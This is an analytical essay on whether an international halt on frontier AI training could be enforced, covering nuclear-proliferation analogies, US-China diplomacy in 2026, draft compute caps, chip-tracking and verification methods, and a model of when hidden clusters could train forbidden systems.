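A state that could exceed a cap may not want to. Nuclear weapons are the best-known example. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Political scientists say a country has nuclear latency if it could build a bomb but hasn't, and they usually measure this by whether it can enrich uranium or separate plutonium. Fuhrmann and Tkach's *Almost Nuclear* (2015), a dataset covering the period since 1939, lists about 30 countries that have built plants to do so. Most of them never made a weapon. Some, such as Japan and Germany, relied on American protection, and others, such as Sweden, began programs and gave them up.

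This record weakens the second step of the argument that a halt becomes unenforceable. When the cost of a capability falls, more states can acquire it, but the number that try can stay small if allies protect them, inspectors watch them and other states would punish them for trying.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits. A better AI model can be sold, whereas a bomb earns its owner no money, so a government gives up much more by halting AI development. Enriching uranium has remained slow and expensive, while the computation needed for a given level of AI keeps getting cheaper. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can also copy them, but each bomb has to be built separately.

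An AI halt differs from nuclear nonproliferation most in the consequences of failure. The nonproliferation treaty survived when India, Pakistan and North Korea built weapons, and most people still consider it a success. For those who fear a single superintelligent system, a halt with the same success rate would be a failure. If the danger is instead misuse or an unstable arms race, a halt that leaves out a few weak states could still do a lot of good.

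### Proposed routes

Most plans begin with the United States and China. The two governments would agree on a cap and then require other countries to accept it as a condition of buying chips. All the near-frontier developers are in those two countries, so the agreement would restrain them from the first day, and the chip supply chain would give the two governments leverage over most other countries. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty followed a similar course. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated most of its text, and it promised states that renounced the bomb access to peaceful nuclear technology.

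The main objection is that neither government trusts the other to stop, and each would lose more from being deceived than from having no agreement. Other states might also see the arrangement as two powers protecting a monopoly, so the plan would need to offer them something, such as access to the best permitted models.

A coalition of middle powers could act without waiting for the United States and China. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could jointly refuse to supply chipmakers until the two larger powers accepted a halt. That would threaten the growth of computing in both countries, but more so in the United States, which relies more on the newest equipment.

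But the threat takes years to work, because existing chips and factories would keep running. The United States could retaliate much sooner by cutting the coalition off from American cloud services and models. *Programmable Sovereignty* similarly argues that when countries outside the two leaders make rules without fallback capacity behind them, whoever controls the underlying hardware can disregard those rules. It proposes that these countries pool enough computing power to make their commitments credible. Such a pool would make the coalition harder to coerce, but would also be another large cluster that a halt had to restrain. The companies that would lose sales, including ASML and SK Hynix, are also among the most valuable in their countries.

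The third route needs no agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describes a standoff it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tries to dominate the others by building superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs and go as far as bombing data centers. Each state, expecting this, would hold back. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that something like this already exists and suggests ways to make it more stable, such as building data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

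The threat of sabotage works only if a rival notices the project in time and correctly judges that it is close to superintelligence. Nobody has a reliable test for that, so a government could start a war over an ordinary commercial model or act too late to stop a dangerous one. Falling costs make detection harder because satellites can find a gigawatt data center but not several hundred chips in an office building. Sabotage could therefore help restrain a handful of huge projects for some years. But under the argument from falling costs, a dangerous system will eventually not need a huge project, and sabotage will then be a poor substitute for an agreement.

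The three routes can support one another. A middle-power coalition could push the United States and China toward talks, and fear of sabotage could make both more willing to accept inspections. Only an agreement that includes both countries would bind all the developers near the frontier, so the other two routes are most useful as ways to reach one.

### Diplomacy in late 2026

The American and Chinese governments are talking about AI, but neither has proposed a halt. After a three-day summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

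Trump and Xi held their third summit of the year in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

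The most specific result concerns military AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Such an agreement would not limit which AI systems either country may train.

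Chips remain a source of conflict between the United States and China. The American rule on overseas data centers took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the big disputes the leaders left unresolved. The same controls would be a halt's main tool, so China, which now sees them as a weapon against it, would have to accept them as a shared safeguard.

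Smaller states have gone further, though only in a declaration. In September the leaders of 20 states and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They ask companies to accept mandatory testing before deploying a model, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed." A meeting is much weaker than a cap, but an institution that could define and verify such thresholds would have two of the things a halt needs. The signatories also want to avoid widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, which suggests they would ask for access to those benefits in return for joining a halt.

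The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. The Dutch government's list of signatories has nine states and nine companies, including France, Japan, the United Kingdom, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six states and ten companies a day after the signing. The developers promise to build mechanisms that can shut down their models, including during training, and all signatories promise to share warnings about serious incidents. The declaration sets no common limit on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA says it lacks teeth. Bessent joined the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

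Twenty-four states have signed at least one of the two documents. They include three of the six essential suppliers (Germany, Japan and the Netherlands) and the United Arab Emirates, one of the Gulf states building large data centers. South Korea, Taiwan, the United States and China have signed neither. Neither document calls for signatories to withhold chips or equipment from anyone.

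## Whether a halt becomes unenforceable after some date

None of the agreements governments signed in 2026 limits training, so a halt would have to begin later, when algorithms are more efficient and chips more plentiful. According to the argument from falling costs, it will eventually be too late to enforce a halt.

Enforceability here means the chance that authorities find a forbidden project and stop it before it succeeds, so it is a matter of degree. People who fear even a single superintelligent system care about stopping every attempt, and the chance of doing that can fall even if inspectors get no worse, because more people may try. If authorities have a 95 percent chance of stopping each attempt, they have only a 36 percent chance of stopping all of 20 independent attempts. At 99 percent per attempt, the chance of stopping all 20 is 82 percent.

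### When a forbidden run fits in a hidden cluster

Suppose that training a model with the forbidden ability takes R FLOP today, and that the largest cluster inspectors would miss can perform D FLOP in a year. Better algorithms divide the requirement by *a* each year, so after t years it is R/a^t. The run fits in the hidden cluster when R/a^T = D, which gives

T = ln(R/D) / ln(a)

Suppose training a model takes 10^27 FLOP today, twice what Grok 4 used. A thousand H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed perform about 1.25×10^25 FLOP in a year, which is one-eightieth of that. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year, the requirement will fall to what those chips can perform in a year after four years. If a halt slows algorithmic progress to a factor of 1.5 each year, this will take about 11 years.

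| Largest cluster inspectors would miss | FLOP in a year | T, a = 3 | T, a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 2×10^23 | 7.8 years | 21 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 1.25×10^25 | 4.0 years | 10.8 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 1.25×10^26 | 1.9 years | 5.1 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 1.25×10^27 | Already past | Already past |

Which row applies depends on how well inspectors can search. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that inspectors could find most facilities with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. If the owner is trying to hide the chips, even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 could go unnoticed. The 10,000 threshold comes from a single study using public information, and intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and colleagues also think clusters of 10,000 would be fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty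 below 100.

R is even less certain. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute writes, in a post explaining the draft agreement's limits, that nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take. Developers can predict a larger model's loss from smaller experiments, but loss does not reliably predict abilities, and the loss predictions assume that algorithms and data stay the same. Each tenfold increase in R adds 2.1 years to T at *a* = 3 and 5.7 years at *a* = 1.5. With a thousand hidden H100s, T ranges from about one year (R = 10^26, *a* = 6.3) to 22 years (R = 10^29, *a* = 1.5).

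If algorithms stopped improving, *a* would equal 1 and the run would never fit, so T would have no finite value. Even at *a* = 1.1, T would be 46 years with a thousand hidden H100s. But progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. At *a* = 1.5, another invention with the same effect would shorten T by almost five years.

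The formula also treats D as fixed. But inspectors find buildings partly by their power use, so D grows if chips do 30 percent more computation per watt each year and the people hiding a cluster can get new chips. If D starts at a thousand H100s, this growth reduces T from 4.0 to 3.2 years at *a* = 3, and from 10.8 to 6.6 years at *a* = 1.5.

A halt would become harder to enforce gradually, with no sudden change at T. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and half of peak speed. If inspectors had a 50 percent chance each year of finding a particular hidden cluster, they would have a 75 percent chance of finding this one before the run ended. If progress cut the training time needed for the same ability to a third each year, a run started a year later would take eight months, and the chance of finding the cluster in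 time would fall to 37 percent. After another year, it would be 14 percent. The 50 percent figure is an assumption, but any steady rate of discovery would produce a gradual decline.

### The limits in the draft agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues combines limits on training with a limit on unmonitored hardware.

| Limit | Rule above the limit | Reason for the level |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP of training | Developers must report the run in advance and get inspectors' approval | Hobbyists would not exceed it by accident, and models trained with this much have so far seemed harmless |
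| 10^23 FLOP of post-training | Ban, including on further training of models older than the agreement | Nobody can recall open weights, but governments can prevent large modifications |
| 10^24 FLOP of training | Ban | It is below the level expected to be dangerous with 2025 algorithms and leaves some room for better ones |
| 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster | The chips must be in a monitored facility | Few individuals own that many, and a run at the ban's threshold would take two years |

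For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers could use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each run in writing at the site. An international technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed ban starts well below the frontier because nobody knows where the danger begins. A limit that is too high could be disastrous, while one that is too low would only sacrifice benefits. The institute also expects any agreement to take one or two years to come into effect, by which time a training run of 10^24 FLOP will produce a better model than it does now. It calls the limits a gamble that nobody can build superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP using the methods known when the halt begins, or with 10^22 FLOP using methods discovered illegally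 afterwards. It concedes that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their plan the world would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, and they repeated this judgment in the July 2026 conference version.

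### Ways to gain time

Lowering the cap each year stops lawful training from reaching the forbidden ability before T, but it does not change T. If R is 10^27, a lawful run of 10^24 FLOP would reach that ability in 6.3 years at *a* = 3, or 17 years at *a* = 1.5. If R is 10^25, the times fall to 2.1 and 5.7 years. The cap has to fall before then, and inspectors have to look for ever smaller clusters to enforce it.

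A falling cap burdens few people at first, since most use existing models rather than train new ones, but it becomes intrusive later. If the limit of 16 H100s shrank threefold a year along with the cap, it would be about five after one year and about one after two and a half. The draft would let the technical body's director lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Lowering the cap could therefore fail if either government refused or if the limit reached equipment that ordinary people own.

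Restricting research into algorithms can gain more time. Reducing *a* from 3 to 1.5 adds about seven years to T if inspectors would miss a thousand H100s. The draft would prohibit doing, funding, teaching or publishing work that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

This is probably the most intrusive measure, because the authorities would have to watch people as well as machines. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, a manageable number, but that tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made some information about nuclear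 weapons secret from the moment anyone created it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that violates freedom of speech.

Research restrictions work best against large teams that need many chips. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people pursuing a different approach on common hardware would be much harder to notice. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* selects 28 promising ways of checking such rules, covering secret projects, declared organizations, declared chips and the spread of the means to do the research. The ranking weighs effectiveness against privacy and difficulty, but it is an informal judgment that was not based on tests.

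Gathering chips into monitored sites lowers D. If inspectors could account for every cluster above 16 H100s instead of only those above 1,000, T would grow from 4.0 to 7.8 years at *a* = 3. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely for permitted work. Large data centers could stay where they are, but smaller clusters would have to move, and governments might compensate their owners.

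The draft gives states 120 days to register and consolidate all clusters above the limit. Its appendix sets a slower schedule. Monitoring would cover clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100 and the rest within two years. The slower schedule seems more realistic for small clusters. Authorities would need sales records and the power to enter private buildings, and governments would have to accept foreign inspectors near sensitive computers.

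Consolidation is most likely to fail if a government helps hide chips from the others. The draft allows up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country, but the executive council must approve each one by consensus. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Each could still use its intelligence services to look for hidden chips. A government could also leave the agreement and seize the chips at its monitored sites. The draft requires a government that leaves to give a year's notice and surrender those chips, and it allows force as a last resort.

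Limiting chip production keeps D from growing and reduces what a departing government could seize. The draft would let production continue under supervision and let the council limit yearly output to replacements and modest growth. It would stop production at any factory that inspectors could not track. Because there are few factories, this measure intrudes least on the public, but it would reduce chipmakers' sales and the supply of permitted AI services.

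According to *How to Catch a GPU*, no one could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips today, and that will likely remain true for some years. But limits on production can't remove the chips already in circulation. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Further work could probably trace many of the others, but about a million might remain unaccounted for.

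Together, these measures could gain a lot of time. If inspectors missed only clusters of 16 H100s or fewer and *a* fell to 1.5, T would be 21 years. But the draft's halt might have to last for decades, and T would reach 40 years only if *a* were no higher than about 1.24.

### What inspectors can verify

Inspectors already have some of the methods they would need, and studies from 2025 and 2026 estimate how long the others would take to develop.

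| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | That a large data center exists, and roughly how big it is | Usable now for large sites |
| Sales records | Who bought which chips | Usable now, with gaps |
| Inspectors on site | That declared chips are present, or switched off | Usable as soon as governments admit them |
| Interviews and whistleblower programs | That someone knows of undeclared chips or research | Usable now, but governments would have to agree on protections |
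| Security features on chips | Where a chip is and what kind of work it is doing | Basic versions in months, stronger ones in two to five years |
| Monitoring devices in data centers, with a jointly verified site to analyze the results | That developers are following the rules, without exposing their secrets | A few years of serious effort |

The last estimate comes from *Verification for International AI Governance*, which finds that inspectors could verify some agreements with existing hardware, but that technical and political barriers would limit the prospects for others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a similar timetable, with minimal methods available in months and more robust ones in a few years if a national government made them a priority.

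*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) draws on published research and 18 expert interviews to assess verification methods by their effectiveness, false alarms, confidentiality, security, speed and cost. It proposes six largely independent layers, using security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices and information from people, so one layer might detect a violation that another missed. Many of the technologies do not exist yet or have had no serious testing.

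The estimate of two to five years for security features on chips dates from 2024. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress by late 2025, so they left the estimate unchanged. They think engineers could add such features to existing chips in one or two years if authorities already knew where the chips were.

A halt could begin before this technology is ready. Under the draft, if inspectors couldn't determine what a data center was doing, its owner would have to switch off the chips, and people on site can check that they are off. Better technology would mainly let more data centers keep running permitted models.

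Finding undeclared sites depends less on new devices. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one independent source among several. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that many data centers below 100 megawatts are too obscure for it to find and could together hold a lot of computing power. Epoch AI uses public information, but a government could also demand sales and electricity records.

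The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario proposes Plan A, under which the United States and China would monitor each other's AI development. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing the plan, report that about 99 percent of AI computing power is in large data centers that the two countries could declare. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a news summary, gives a target of tracking 98.5 percent of chips and a timeline of one to two years for developing the technology.

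Whether that would be enough depends on the agreement's purpose. If 1.5 percent of the 15 million H100-equivalents that existed in January 2026 escaped tracking and someone gathered them in one place, they could perform about 2.8×10^27 FLOP in a year. This is nearly three times R in the example, so the gap would be serious for a halt that had to prevent every dangerous run. Plan A would let monitored projects keep advancing, and its supporters argue that a secret project on smuggled chips could not keep up with them. But *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that the team disagrees about secret projects and that its model of them is substantially uncertain.

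### Forecasts of dangerous capability

T is the time until a hidden cluster could train a forbidden model, but a leading company with far more computation could train one sooner. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

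Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and its guess that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. From these figures, they calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. METR would not be surprised by any total speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Several ways of projecting the trend give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

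These forecasts have changed quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved the median date for automating software engineering from late 2029 to mid-2028. Less than three months before the November update, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance of the acceleration the group now infers. Both revisions were toward earlier dates, but their size means the exact year deserves little confidence.

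Counting from December 2026, a T of four years ends in late 2030 and a T of 11 years in 2037. If the forecasts are roughly right, leading companies will build dangerous systems well before anyone could with a thousand hidden H100s. The urgent deadline for starting a halt would then be the point at which those companies build them. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which Scher and colleagues expect to require more invasive monitoring.

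Faster AI research would also shorten T. If algorithms improved 1.7 times as fast as they do at *a* = 3, T for a thousand hidden H100s would fall from 4.0 to 2.3 years. A halt that restricted research might prevent much of this acceleration, but existing models could still help people who broke the rules.

The AI Futures Project is more optimistic about how long monitoring could work. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*, the plan assumes that untrackable computing will not be feasible for about ten years. In the example with a thousand hidden H100s, T reaches ten years only if *a* falls to about 1.55. The assumption is therefore plausible if a deal greatly slows algorithmic research, but not if progress continues at its past rate.

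### The dispute over a closing window

The best argument that a halt will become unenforceable after some date is that the effects of delay are hard to reverse. People can't unlearn a better algorithm, and governments can't easily recover chips sold without records. Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year before a halt and 1.5-fold a year during it. Each year of delay then shortens T by 2.7 years, because ln 3 / ln 1.5 is 2.7. Waiting four years would use up all 11 years that a halt starting today would have in the example. Scher and colleagues add that more governments may build secret facilities as they recognize the military value of AI.

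Others could argue that a halt was never enforceable. If 100,000 hidden chips could escape inspectors, or if the dangerous ability takes much less than 10^27 FLOP, a determined enough violator could already succeed. A reader of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute post suggested that 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in about a day, might be enough for superintelligence. The reader concluded that enforcing a limit that low would be impractical and that plans should not depend on it.

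Politics could also prevent enforcement at any level of technology. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that monitoring can help show whether a state has broken an agreement but can't give it a reason to stay in one as technology, leaders and relative power change. The two sides would also have to trust the initial declarations, the inspectors and each other's promise not to use inspections for spying. Friedman notes that, by Plan A's own assessment, many essential systems do not exist yet.

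There is also a good case that a halt does not become unenforceable on any particular date. *How to Catch a GPU* divides enforcement into keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing new chips under control, and finding hidden ones. The first two get more expensive as the computation needed for a violation falls, but they do not stop working at a particular cluster size. If authorities track all new chips from the start, they need to search only for those that were already hidden. Informants can also reveal projects of any size. A halt that stops only most attempts might delay superintelligence by years, and research restrictions can lengthen T while the halt is in force.

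The evidence that a halt becomes harder to enforce over time is stronger than the evidence that it becomes unenforceable after some date. Algorithms have improved for more than a decade and the stock of chips is growing, so inspectors will probably have a harder job in 2030 than in 2027. But estimates of T range from zero to decades, and part of that range depends on what governments do. Companies have trained models with up to 5×10^26 FLOP without producing superintelligence, which suggests that known methods require more than that, and Scher and colleagues think that large secret government sites probably do not exist yet. The claim that no window ever existed is therefore too strong on technical grounds. Friedman's political objection is harder to answer, because no calculation of T can show that governments would keep an agreement.

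Governments could narrow the range before any agreement. Scher and colleagues recommend funding trial searches with satellite data and public information. Trials that included clusters of known size for the searchers to find would measure D. At *a* = 3, T differs by almost six years between a search that misses 16 H100s and one that misses 10,000.
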